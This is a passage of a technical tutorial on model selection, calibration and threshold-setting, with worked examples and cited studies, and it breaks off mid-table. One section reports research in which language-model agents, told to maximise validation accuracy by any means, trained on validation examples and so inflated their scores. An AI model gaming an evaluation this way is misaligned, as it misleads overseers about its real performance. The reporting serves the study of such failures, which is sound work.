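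The five outer rounds may choose five different settings, so the average doesn't describe any one model. Baygin and colleagues describe it as an evaluation of the selection algorithm. To get a model for use, the developer runs the inner search once more on all the data. The nested score estimates how well that procedure does with four fifths of the data, so the score is usually slightly pessimistic. It can still mislead if the labels are wrong or the data is unrepresentative.

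Cawley and Talbot measured how much skipping the nesting lowers the estimated error. They used ten-fold cross-validation on the 13 datasets to estimate the error of a classifier with only two hyperparameters. They chose the hyperparameters either once, on all the data before dividing it into folds, or anew in each fold, from the training part alone. Choosing them beforehand made the error look lower on all 13 datasets, by 0.28 points on average and by 1.19 on a breast cancer dataset. In a separate comparison free of this bias, three kinds of classifier differed by only about 0.2 points on that dataset.

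Cawley and Talbot found a subtler problem in a shortcut that was then common. Researchers had 100 random divisions of each dataset, tuned on only the first five, and used the median settings for all 100. Some test examples had therefore influenced the settings. But the estimated error was still too low on artificial data with no overlap between tuning and testing. The median of five searches varies less than the result of one search, so the shortcut tested a better procedure than the one a user with a single dataset would run.

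Researchers still use nested cross-validation when they have little data and many pipelines to compare. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026), which tried to predict hundreds of life outcomes, used five inner folds to choose a pipeline and five outer folds to score it, so that a lucky result during selection would not inflate the reported score.

*Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) dissents, arguing that nested cross-validation is usually more than is needed to choose a classifier. That is plausible for the choice alone, because a bias that raises all scores equally doesn't change their order. But the bias isn't always equal. Cawley and Talbot found that the median shortcut significantly favoured one of two classifiers on five of the 13 datasets. Even when the order is right, the winner's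 score is too high to report.

### Retraining on training and validation data

After choosing a version, the developer can generally add the validation examples to the training data and retrain safely with the chosen settings, as long as those settings are usable without a validation split and the test split stays out. The developer also must not quote the old validation score, or a new score on the same examples, as the retrained model's accuracy. The calibration examples should stay out too, so that the developer can use them to refit the probability map and threshold.

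Early stopping often breaks the first condition, because once the validation data is merged into the training data, no held-out examples remain for deciding when to stop. The developer can fix the number of training steps in advance, based on the earlier run, but the best number may change with the amount of data. *Machine learning models for Si nanoparticle growth in nonthermal plasma* (2025) keeps one fold as a validation set for its neural networks and boosted trees, which need one during training, but trains models such as linear regression on the training and validation data combined.

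### Agents that search for models

Language-model agents can now write, train and compare many versions of a model without help, so they choose between versions far more often than a person would. In MLE-bench, a common test of these agents, they enter past competitions from the website Kaggle and win a medal if their test score would have ranked high enough among the human entrants.

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) studied four agents on the easier competitions. Each agent had 24 hours to write and revise programs, scored them by five-fold cross-validation, and submitted the one with the best validation score. The best agent won a medal in 47.7% of attempts this way. When the researchers instead picked the final program by its test score, the agents' medal rates rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent.

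The researchers also let the agents use test scores throughout the search, which raised the medal rate by 9.4 to 16.6 points. Using test scores only to pick the final program gave the whole improvement for two of the agents and more than 60% of it for the other two. The searches were therefore finding good programs that the agents did not select at the end.

But the 9 to 13 points is more than a better selection rule could gain, because it compares a realistic choice with the program that had the highest test score. Test scores are noisy too, so picking the highest one introduces selection bias, and part of that score is due to luck.

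*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) changed how the agent's programs were scored. The labelled data was split once, with 80% for the agent to train on, 10% to guide the search and 10% to choose the final program. The agent never saw the labels in the last two parts, and a separate system computed the scores. On 30 competitions, the program chosen this way came within about 4 percentile points, on the human leaderboard, of the one with the best test score. These percentile ranks can't be compared directly with the medal rates.

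| Scoring during the search | Percentile rank after 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agent scores its own programs on splits that it chooses | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed splits, hidden labels, separate scoring | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Choosing the final program on the untouched 10% instead of the 10% that had guided the search made little difference. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy evaluation, such as lucky splits and bugs in scoring code, rather than from programs adapting to particular validation examples.

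This fits the formula for selection bias. When all versions are scored on the same examples, their errors are correlated and partly cancel in a comparison. When each version gets its own split, the errors are closer to independent, and the luckiest split has more influence on the choice. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of fixed splits. Schneider and colleagues found, by contrast, that in tuning runs using a single validation split and AUC, drawing a new split for each setting led to better final choices, even though it inflated the winner's validation score further.

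Luck inflates the chosen version's score much less when the validation set is large. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026, *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*) gave agents five classification tasks with 5,000 to 50,000 validation examples and told them only whether each new model beat the best so far. After up to 50 attempts, validation and holdout accuracy differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points. For 50 independent versions with 80% accuracy and 5,000 examples, the formula gives a bias of 1.3 points.

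The same agents did much worse when the researchers let them read the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result, often because the agents had trained on validation examples. Correcting for the number of versions would not account for this leakage into the weights. Some newer benchmarks guard against both problems by hiding the final score from the agent. In AutoResearchExam, from Bespoke Labs, agents work on 29 research tasks and optimise a visible validation score, while a hidden test measures their progress.

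### Two examples of practice

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, trained language models to prefer safe responses to harmful ones by presenting pairs of responses in stages, from easy to hard. They used roughly 70% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. The validation split served only to choose the number of stages, which they set at three. They report accuracy on the test split, so any luck in that choice doesn't inflate it.

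By their own account, they made one other choice without using the validation split. For one of the three models, they shortened each stage of their own method from five passes over the data to four, because five had slightly harmed the quality of its responses. They also plotted progress on the test split during training. That does no harm if nobody acts on the curves, but plotting the validation split instead would have removed any doubt about whether someone did.

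*Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* deals with choosing between versions of a method. Its authors recorded each of eight versions of their recipe, with a time stamp, before computing that version's results. They also list 27 ideas that didn't help, which gives some sense of how many candidates the final recipe beat. They ran the same registered tests on the 11 development datasets, which had shaped the recipe, and on the six further datasets. Each test checks whether the recipe is at most 0.5 points worse than a rival.

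| Rival method, with 8,192 labels | Recipe's lead on the 11 development datasets | Lead on the six further datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +0.34 | −0.39 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | +0.36 | +0.21 |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | −0.09 | −1.30 |

The recipe passed all three of these tests on the development datasets and none of them on the further datasets. Its last revision, which added more prompt templates, shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. It raised average accuracy on the development datasets by 0.22 points with 512 labels and 0.11 with 8,192, but changed it by −0.13 and +0.05 points, respectively, on the further datasets.

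Selection bias is a likely cause of these drops, but the paper names two limits of the comparison besides the low power of tests on six datasets. First, five of the six further datasets have between 5 and 14 classes, compared with two of the 11 development datasets, so the recipe may simply suit tasks with few classes. Second, the authors ran three of the six only after seeing results on the other three, and scored all six with the previous version of the recipe before the final one.

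## Calibrating probabilities on data the model was not trained on

Once the developer has chosen a version, its weights stay fixed, but its probabilities may still be wrong. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the requests it rates as 80% likely to be harmful are harmful. An accurate classifier can still be poorly calibrated, for example if it gets 90% of requests right but gives every answer a confidence of 99%. A developer who sends only the low-confidence requests to a human reviewer would then send far too few.

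The usual remedy is to keep the classifier's weights fixed and fit a small correction that maps its scores to better probabilities. This correction should be fitted on labelled examples that the classifier was not trained on.

### Why training examples mislead

Most classifiers learn by minimising log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The loss on an example is 0.105 when p is 0.9, 0.010 when p is 0.99 and 0.001 when p is 0.999. A network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can therefore keep lowering its training loss just by becoming more confident.

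Guo, Pleiss and colleagues suggested in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that this might explain the overconfidence they found in image classifiers of the time, though they didn't claim to have proved it. They trained one network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss on the test images got worse, so its estimates of its chance of being right were getting worse even as it classified more images correctly.

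The network assigns a probability close to 1 to its prediction on each training example, and these predictions are almost always right, so a correction fitted to them would leave its confidence unchanged or even raise it.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that language models pretrained in a single pass over a large dataset are often well calibrated, since they have had little chance to overfit. Fine-tuning usually makes several passes over a much smaller dataset, and calibration tends to get worse. The harmful-request classifier in the running example is a fine-tuned language model, so its developer should expect to need to correct its probabilities.

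### Temperature scaling

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T first:

p_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T)

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal and so lowers the model's confidence, while a temperature below 1 raises it. The developer picks the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on the calibration split.

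With two classes, only the difference z between the logits matters, and the confidence in the predicted class is 1/(1 + exp(−|z|/T)). Suppose the 500 calibration examples for the probability map consist of 300 clear-cut requests, where |z| is 4, and 200 harder ones, where |z| is 2. The classifier gets 264 of the clear-cut requests right (88%) and 146 of the harder ones (73%).

| T | Confidence on clear-cut requests (88% right) | Confidence on harder requests (73% right) | Log loss |
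|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 0.566 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 0.453 |
| 3 | 79.1% | 66.1% | 0.474 |

The best temperature is almost exactly 2, with a standard error of about 0.16 on these 500 examples. On real data, a single temperature will usually fit some groups of requests better than others.

Finding T is easy because the loss has only one minimum. *VOLTA* gives a short proof. Write β for 1/T. The loss on an example whose correct class is y is

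−β·z_y + ln Σ exp(β·z_j)

The first term is a straight line in β and the second curves upwards, so their sum curves upwards, and so does the average over all examples. *VOLTA* (2026) uses this fact when it refits a network's temperature after training. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues find the minimum by halving a search interval 30 times. However, in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) found that the original public code for temperature scaling sometimes failed to converge. Across their 1,365 experiments, that code raised the log loss by 0.028 on average, while a better implementation of the same method lowered it by 0.015. The maintainers have since fixed the code.

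Dividing the logits by T never changes which class has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same. With two classes, it doesn't change the order of the requests, so AUC stays the same too. But a request with z = 0 keeps a probability of 50% at every temperature. If the classifier's probabilities for "harmful" are consistently too high, the developer needs Platt scaling, a method from 1999 that also adds a constant to the scaled logit. Temperature scaling is the special case with the constant fixed at zero.

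### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never be corrected to a lower probability. Among the curves that satisfy this, it fits the one with the smallest squared error on the calibration split.

For example, six requests sorted by increasing score might be labelled benign, benign, harmful, benign, harmful, harmful, or 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The fitted probabilities can't decrease as the score rises, but the third label is higher than the fourth, so the method replaces both with their average. The fitted probabilities are then 0, 0, ½, ½, 1, 1. With more examples, the method keeps merging neighbouring groups that are out of order until the probabilities never decrease.

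The result can fit a shape that no single temperature could match, but it can also fit noise. Here, two benign examples were enough to assign a probability of exactly zero to every request with a similarly low score. If one of those requests turns out to be harmful, its log loss is infinite.

The methods differ greatly in how much they fit.

| Method | What it fits | Parameters for K classes | For 100 classes |
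|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One divisor for all logits | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | A multiplier and a constant for each class | 2K | 200 |
| Matrix scaling | A full matrix of multipliers, and a constant for each class | K(K + 1) | 10,100 |
| Isotonic regression | A rising step curve for each class | Set by the data, up to one step per example in each curve | Set by the data |

### Expected calibration error

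To measure calibration, Guo and colleagues used the expected calibration error (ECE), which earlier researchers had introduced. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. In the worked example, the two kinds of request form two bins. Before scaling, the gaps are 10.2 and 15.1 percentage points, and the ECE is 0.6 × 10.2 + 0.4 × 15.1, or 12.2 points. At T = 2, the ECE is 0.1 points.

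ECE depends on how the predictions are binned, which is its best-known weakness. In a wide bin, overconfident and underconfident predictions cancel out, so the ECE is too low. In a bin with few examples, the accuracy is noisy, and because ECE uses absolute values, the noise adds up across bins instead of averaging out. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives all 500 requests a confidence close to 80%, and the developer sorts them into ten bins of 50. The accuracy in each bin has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 5.7 points, and the average absolute gap between accuracy and confidence is about 0.8 times that. The measured ECE would be about 4.5 points, although the true calibration error is zero.

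*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) works out how to balance the two problems for two-class tasks. Its bound on the total error is smallest when the number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of examples, n, and the bound then shrinks as 1/n^(1/3). Halving the bound therefore takes eight times as many examples, compared with four times for halving the error in a measured accuracy.

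ECE also doesn't measure whether the classifier can tell the classes apart. If 30% of requests are harmful, a classifier that outputs 30% for every request has an ECE near zero but can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Log loss and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probabilities and the true labels, penalise both poor calibration and failure to tell the classes apart. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares corrections by how much they reduce such a score. A correction uses only the classifier's output, so it can't add information about the classes. If the score improves on test data, the calibration must have improved by more than any loss in the ability to tell classes apart.

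### Which correction works best

Guo and colleagues popularised temperature scaling because it worked well for such a simple method. On CIFAR-100, with 5,000 validation images, it cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression cut it to 5.0%. Although matrix scaling includes temperature scaling as a special case, it raised the ECE to 25.5% because it had more parameters than there were validation images. The methods were closer on text datasets. On a five-class movie review task, isotonic regression had an ECE of 1.7% and temperature scaling 2.6%.

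Later comparisons support the preference for smooth corrections, with some qualifications. *CalArena* covers nearly 2,000 model-dataset pairs. On two-class tasks, the three best methods on average were all closely related to Platt scaling. Methods that sort scores into bins did worse. They looked good on ECE but often made the Brier score worse than no correction. Standard isotonic regression lost to a variant that joins its steps with sloping lines. How much calibration helps depends on the model. For image classifiers, leaving the probabilities uncorrected beat fewer than a fifth of the methods on average, but for older kinds of model on two-class tabular data, no method consistently improved on the original probabilities. Berta and colleagues included no language models, so their ranking is only indirect evidence about how to calibrate a classifier built on one.

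The number of parameters in a calibration method is an imperfect guide to how well it performs. In *Structured Matrix Scaling*, plain matrix scaling made log loss worse on almost half of 65 tabular datasets. Berta and colleagues then added penalties that keep the extra parameters near zero when calibration data are scarce, and matrix scaling outperformed every other method. Isotonic regression had the worst log loss because it assigned some outcomes zero probability, but it was competitive with temperature scaling on the Brier score.

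Temperature scaling can also fail. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) tested corrections on a dataset of telephone customers who might cancel their contracts. The models were combinations of decision trees. Some gave extra weight to the rarer class during training, which pushed their probabilities into two clusters. A single temperature couldn't correct that shape, and isotonic regression was the best method for four of the five models. The result comes from one dataset, but it is a good reason to plot the scores before choosing a method.

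### The Laya study

*Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (Nandakishore, 2026) measures several of these risks in Laya Typed-Decisions, a small released classifier with 421 million parameters. The model reads a business case and answers set questions about it by choosing between options, judging whether a statement is true or giving a rating. Its benchmark has 1,200 training cases and 400 test cases, with five questions per case. Nandakishore wrote down the analysis plan before fitting anything (preregistration), and language-model agents then carried it out.

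The released model was right on 76.7% of the test questions, but its average confidence was only 55.3%. Accuracy was higher than confidence in every bin, so the ECE equaled the difference of 21.4 points, however Nandakishore drew the bins. ECE doesn't measure the direction of the error, which matters when a system passes uncertain answers to a stronger judge. Such a system will let mistakes through if the model is overconfident, and will send the judge many answers that don't need checking if it is underconfident.

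The model was difficult to calibrate properly because its developers had trained it on all 1,200 training cases, so the only labelled data it hadn't seen was the test split. Nandakishore therefore used two tracks, both of which kept all five questions about a case in the same split. Track A kept the released model and halved the test split, with 200 cases (1,000 answers) for calibration and 200 for the final evaluation. Track B fine-tuned the base model again on 960 of the training cases and used the other 240 for calibration, which left all 400 test cases for the final evaluation. Track A shows whether the released model's calibration can be fixed, but its final test is smaller. Track B evaluates the whole recipe without using any test cases for calibration, although the resulting model has different weights from the released one. The retrained model's accuracy was 77.1%, practically the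 same as the released model's.

Track B also allowed a direct test of calibrating on training examples. Using the same model weights both times, Nandakishore fitted one temperature for each of the three question types, first on the clean validation cases and then on 400 answers from cases the model had trained on. The clean temperatures were 0.58, 0.54 and 0.64, and the contaminated ones were 0.40, 0.31 and 0.22. The contaminated fit raised the model's confidence too far because the model did better on cases it had trained on than it would on new ones. ECE on the test split was 0.024 with the clean temperatures and 0.087 with the contaminated ones.

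The contaminated sample was a third the size of the clean one, but noise alone seems unlikely to have lowered all three temperatures so much. The experiment probably overstates the effect on the released model, because its developers fitted temperatures on held-back questions from cases that the model had only partly seen.

Futami and Fujisawa show that calibrating on reused training data does not always do serious harm. They corrected image classifiers by binning, using either the whole training set or 100 separate examples. With standard training, reuse gave a smaller ECE gap on handwritten digits (0.006 against 0.009) but a larger one on photographs (0.020 against 0.014). In their theory, the harm depends on how much information a model's outputs contain about which examples it trained on. If they contain little, a large training set can be better than a tiny separate one, but a developer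 usually can't be sure of that without separate data to check it on.

### One temperature against a flexible curve

In Track A, Nandakishore compared six configurations, including the unmodified released model. The table omits one, which gave the same results as the three temperatures.

| Correction | Log loss on the calibration half | Log loss on the evaluation half | ECE on the evaluation half |
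|---|---|---|---|
| None (as released) | 0.711 | 0.703 | 0.204 |
| One temperature | 0.520 | 0.536 | 0.037 |
| Three temperatures | 0.517 | 0.535 | 0.040 |
| Vector scaling on one question type | 0.507 | 0.535 | 0.031 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.446 | 0.774 | 0.051 |

A single temperature of 0.469 removed most of the calibration error. Dividing the logits by it raises a confidence of 60% between two options to 70%. The model's developers had shipped the model with temperatures between 1.25 and 1.98, which lower confidence, but on this benchmark confidence needed to be raised. Much of the remaining ECE of 0.037 could be sampling noise, because there were only 1,000 answers in 15 bins. For the same reason, the small differences between the temperature methods and vector scaling mean little.

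Under the plan, however, Nandakishore had to use whichever method had the lowest log loss on the calibration half, which was isotonic regression rather than a single temperature. On the evaluation half, isotonic regression had the highest log loss of any method. It was also higher than with no correction, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. Its curves typically had about 21 points each, enough to fit noise in 1,000 answers, and they gave probabilities near zero to some answers that proved correct. The 95% interval for its log loss, 0.63 to 1.03, is above the interval for a single temperature, 0.49 to 0.60.

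By ECE alone, isotonic regression would have looked like a success, since it cut the error by three quarters.

The rule chooses a correction by its loss on the data used to fit it, which favours the most flexible candidate, just as choosing a model by its training error does. Track B's rule also chose isotonic regression. There it did lower the test log loss by 0.046, but the improvement wasn't significant, and a single temperature lowered the loss by 0.097. Cross-validation within the calibration split would have given a fairer comparison.

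### A threshold fitted on the same cases

Nandakishore next used the corrected probabilities to set a rule under which the system would accept an answer if its probability reached a threshold and otherwise pass the question to a stronger judge. The plan was to choose, from twelve thresholds, the lowest at which no more than 10% of the accepted answers in the calibration half were wrong. That threshold was 0.70, at which 9.2% were wrong. In the evaluation half, 14.0% of the accepted answers were wrong, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 17%.

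The evaluation half wasn't harder than the calibration half. Ranking answers by the released model's own confidence and accepting the same share, 64.4%, gives an error of 14.3% in the calibration half and 12.7% in the evaluation half. With the isotonic probabilities, the errors are 9.2% and 13.0%. The correction therefore lowered the measured error by about five points in the calibration half but didn't lower it in the evaluation half.

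This happened because Nandakishore had fitted the isotonic curves and the threshold on the same 1,000 answers. A single rising curve can't change the order of the answers, but this method used a separate curve for each option of each question type, and together they could. The curves lowered the model's confidence where it had made mistakes in the calibration half, and many of those mistakes dropped below the threshold. The curves had not been fitted to the model's mistakes in new cases. A single temperature is much less able to fit particular mistakes. With a threshold of 0.75, it gave an error of 9.4% in the calibration half and 10.0% in the evaluation half, although Nandakishore calculated this only after seeing the failure.

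In Track B the error rose from 8.7% to 10.3%. The interval for the 10.3% figure includes 10%, so Track B is weaker evidence of a failure than Track A, even though Nandakishore counts both as misses.

The accepted answers were still right more often than answers overall (86.0% compared with 76.4% in Track A). But some accepted answers were wrong despite extreme confidence. For one security incident, the model gave the wrong severity rating, and its confidence was exactly 1.0 because the top step of an isotonic curve was 1.

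Nandakishore proposes two remedies. One is to fit the correction on half of the calibration cases and choose the threshold on the other half. The other is to require that an upper confidence bound on the error, not the error itself, stay below 10%. The original threshold, with an upper bound of 11.6%, would have failed this test. Under the stricter rule, the threshold would have been 0.80, with an error of 10.1% in the evaluation half, but the system would have accepted 53% of the answers instead of 67%.

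Using separate halves of the data for the two steps addresses the cause directly, but Nandakishore didn't try this, and with 200 cases each half would be small. The confidence bound uses all the data for both steps, but it bounds errors that the curves have already made look too low, so it may have come close to working here partly by luck. A developer could combine the two remedies, and the running example already has separate data for the probability map and the threshold. This leaves open whether any such threshold comes with a formal guarantee.

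### The study's limits and its log of test use

The results come from one model and one benchmark, and 200 cases is a small sample for choosing a correction or a threshold. The labels are also synthetic. The benchmark treats the average of three answers from a language model as the truth for each question, so a calibrated confidence of 80% means an 80% chance of agreeing with that model. In an extra test on 120 statements about 24 invented documents, accuracy was 61.7%, and no threshold brought the error among accepted answers down to 10%. The study provides no evidence to support using the corrected probabilities on other kinds of cases.

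Its record of test use is unusually thorough. Nandakishore lists every occasion on which the software read test cases after the plan was fixed:

- an accidental rerun on 100 cases, minutes after the plan took effect
- the fitting pass on the calibration half, and two attempts at it that crashed
- one pass over the evaluation half
- one pass over all 400 cases for the retrained model and for each comparison model
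- robustness tests, which used only the calibration half
- reruns of all 400 cases the next day to investigate a discrepancy, with no fitting

The log also records that Nandakishore ran the released model on all 400 test cases before finalizing the plan, which broke the plan's own rule that the test split stay closed until then. The evaluation half was therefore not completely fresh, and Nandakishore already knew that the model was underconfident. That knowledge could have influenced the choice of research questions, but it can hardly explain the large gain from a temperature fitted on the other half.

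### Sharing one validation set

Many developers don't have enough labelled data for a separate calibration split. Guo and colleagues say that the data used to tune hyperparameters can also be used to fit a temperature, and this has become common practice. Both *CalArena* and *Structured Matrix Scaling* chose tuned models by their validation scores and then fitted the corrections on the same validation predictions. Both still report improvements on test data.

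Fitting a single temperature causes very little overfitting. By a standard approximation, fitting d parameters to n examples raises the log loss on new data by about d/(2n) above the best the method could achieve. For one temperature and 500 examples, that is 0.001, compared with a gain of 0.11 in the worked example. For vector scaling with 100 classes and 5,000 examples, it is 0.02, and the method may still be worthwhile. The approximation holds only when d is much smaller than n, so it doesn't apply to matrix scaling with 10,100 parameters on the same data, or to an isotonic curve with many steps. Those methods need strong regularization or much more data.

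In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues tested using the same validation split to fit temperatures and choose a checkpoint. They recommend fitting a temperature at every checkpoint and keeping the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss after scaling, because overconfidence is easier to fix later than a poor ability to tell classes apart. Fitting and scoring each temperature on the full validation split worked as well as a five-fold version that always scored on separate examples, "perhaps because it only fits a single parameter". On CIFAR-100, choosing checkpoints this way lowered one network's test log loss from 1.015 to 0.983, with temperature scaling in both cases. On tabular data, the advantage became clear only at about 10,000 examples, of which 1,600 were for validation.

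But having few parameters doesn't prevent bias in the temperature if it is fitted on the same examples used to choose the model. In the earlier case of 100 equally good versions with a true accuracy of 80%, the winner is expected to score 84.5% on 500 validation examples. A temperature fitted on those examples makes the average confidence roughly match the inflated score, so the classifier will be overconfident by around 4.5 points on new requests. If the versions' errors have a correlation of 0.75, the overconfidence is about 2.2 points.

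Sharing the validation split is therefore fairly safe when the correction has one or two parameters and the selection bias is small, either because the split is large or because the developer compared only a few similar versions. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) tested this using a single split, 5% of the data, first to decide when to stop training a group of networks and then to fit their temperature. Fitting the temperature brought no significant or consistent improvement. The paper suggests that further calibration has a negligible effect on networks this well regularised, whose training already limited overfitting. Because the temperature made so little difference, the experiment is weak evidence on whether sharing the split does harm.

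With 1,000 validation examples and a hundred versions to compare, the developer in the running example is better off keeping the two sets of 500 separate. If there were only three versions and one temperature to fit, the developer could use all 1,000 examples both to choose a version and to fit the temperature. This would make the choice and the temperature more precise, and would inflate the chosen version's measured accuracy by about one percentage point at most.

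## What a threshold guarantees and whether it holds on a new dataset

The developer in the running example has chosen a version, corrected its probabilities and kept 500 benign requests for setting the threshold. Suppose the developer wants to flag no more than 1% of benign requests. A threshold that flags five of the 500, which is exactly 1%, flags about 1.2% of new benign requests on average. We can explain the difference, and find the right threshold, with a short argument about ranks.

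### The rank argument

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes split conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to turn any model's scores into sets of plausible labels. In the running example, "benign" drops out of a request's set when the score passes a threshold, and the classifier then flags the request.

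The method assumes that the 500 calibration requests and a new benign request are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. The classifier gives each of the 501 requests a score, with higher scores for requests that look more harmful. If no two scores are equal, the new request is as likely to have the lowest score as the second lowest, and so on up to the highest, so each of the 501 ranks has probability 1/501. Write s₍ₖ₎ for the k-th smallest calibration score. The new score is above s₍ₖ₎ exactly when its rank is k + 1 or higher, so

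P(new score > s₍ₖ₎) = (501 − k)/501

A threshold that flags five of the 500 calibration requests is at the 495th smallest score, which gives 6/501, or 1.2%. Flagging only scores above the 496th smallest gives 5/501, or just under 1.0%. In general, for n calibration scores and a target rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Here, 501 × 0.99 is 495.99, which rounds up to 496. With fewer than 99 benign examples, k would be larger than n for a 1% target, so the method sets an infinite threshold and the classifier flags nothing.

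The argument doesn't depend on how good the classifier is. If its scores were random, it would still flag about 1% of benign requests, but it would also catch only about 1% of harmful ones. A threshold set on benign requests limits only the false positive rate, so the developer has to measure the false negative rate separately. A change in the share of harmful requests in the traffic doesn't affect this limit.

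The developer must finalize the scores before using the calibration examples. The threshold for the Laya model missed its 10% limit because Nandakishore had already fitted the probability curves on the calibration answers.

### An average guarantee and a high-probability one

The figure of 5/501 is an average over both new requests and possible calibration samples. The developer has only one calibration sample, and the threshold set from it may have a false positive rate above or below 1%.

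The distribution of this rate has a simple form. Replace each benign score with the share of the benign population that scores below it. For continuous scores, these shares are uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the original scores. The false positive rate at s₍₄₉₆₎ is then one minus the 496th smallest of 500 uniform draws, which follows a Beta(5, 496) distribution. Its mean is 5/501, and its variance is

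(5 · 496)/(501² · 502) ≈ 0.0000197

The standard deviation is therefore about 0.44 percentage points. In 90% of calibration samples, the true false positive rate would be between about 0.4% and 1.8%.

The same reasoning gives the chance that a threshold's true rate exceeds the 1% limit. This happens when too few of the 500 calibration scores fall in the top 1% of the benign population. The number of scores in that top 1% has a binomial distribution with 500 trials and probability 0.01.

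| Flag scores above the | Calibration examples flagged | Average false positive rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 495th smallest | 5 | 1.2% | 62% |
| 496th smallest | 4 | 1.0% | 44% |
| 498th smallest | 2 | 0.6% | 12% |
| 499th smallest | 1 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 500th smallest | 0 | 0.2% | 0.7% |

A developer who wants to be 90% sure of staying within the limit must use the 499th smallest score. This high-probability guarantee requires a stricter threshold, which misses more harmful requests. More calibration data allows a less strict threshold. With 5,000 benign examples, the developer could flag 40 of them, or 0.8%, and still be 90% sure.

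Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes. With that many, the true error rate for a 10% target is typically between 8% and 12%. Their advice suits a 1% target less well, because with 1,000 benign examples the true error rate has a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points, almost a third of the target.

Both kinds of guarantee also hold only on average across different types of request. If 5% of benign requests are about medication, the classifier could flag 20% of those and no other benign requests, and its overall false positive rate would still be 1%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend setting a separate threshold for each group that matters, using calibration examples from that group. But only about 25 of the developer's 500 examples would be about medication, far fewer than the 99 needed for a 1% target.

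### Learn-then-Test

The table works because raising the threshold can only lower the false positive rate. Other error rates are less orderly. The share of harmful requests among those the classifier allows, for example, can go up or down as the threshold changes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a method that doesn't need this regularity. It treats the choice of threshold as a series of statistical tests:

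1. Freeze the classifier. List the candidate thresholds and put them in order, starting with those most likely to meet the limit, without looking at the calibration data.
2. For each threshold, take as the null hypothesis that its true error rate is above the limit α.
3. Compute a p-value, which for yes-or-no errors is the chance of seeing so few errors in the calibration data if the true rate were exactly α.
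4. Go through the thresholds in order. Certify each one whose p-value is at most δ, the accepted chance of a mistake, and stop at the first that fails.
5. Use any certified threshold. If there are none, don't deploy the classifier with a threshold from this list.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified threshold meets the limit. The developer can therefore choose among them using the same calibration data, for instance by taking the one that catches the most harmful requests.

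Testing many thresholds requires no correction for multiple testing because the procedure stops at the first failure. It can certify a threshold that breaks the limit only if it certifies the earliest such threshold in the list, which happens with probability at most δ. The argument fails if the developer chooses the order after seeing the calibration data.

In the running example, the p-values are the chances in the last column of the table. With δ = 10%, the procedure certifies thresholds that flag none or one of the 500 benign examples and stops when a threshold flags two. The simpler Bonferroni correction, which Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe, allows the thresholds to be tested in any order but divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 100 thresholds, each would need a p-value of 0.001 or less. The lowest possible p-value, for a threshold that flags no benign examples, is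 0.0066, so none would pass.

### How often chosen thresholds exceed their limits

*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) compares Learn-then-Test with two simpler rules. The comparison includes models that return a score for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to block a message, and some specialist and fine-tuned classifiers. The six datasets cover content moderation, attempts to hijack a model's instructions, unsafe behaviour by AI agents and search result filtering.

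Each setting limited the share of harmful items among those a system allows, or the share of relevant documents among those it discards. The six limits ranged from 5% to 50%, and applying each to 47 combinations of model and dataset gave 282 settings.

The naive rule allows every item whose predicted probability of harm is below the limit. If the model were perfectly calibrated, a limit of 10% would mean that fewer than 10% of the allowed items are harmful. The empirical rule picks the threshold that blocks the fewest harmless items while keeping the observed error on the calibration data within the limit. Learn-then-Test used δ = 10%.

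| Rule | Settings with a measurable test error | Share of these over the limit | Mean excess (points) | Largest excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 | 73.3 |
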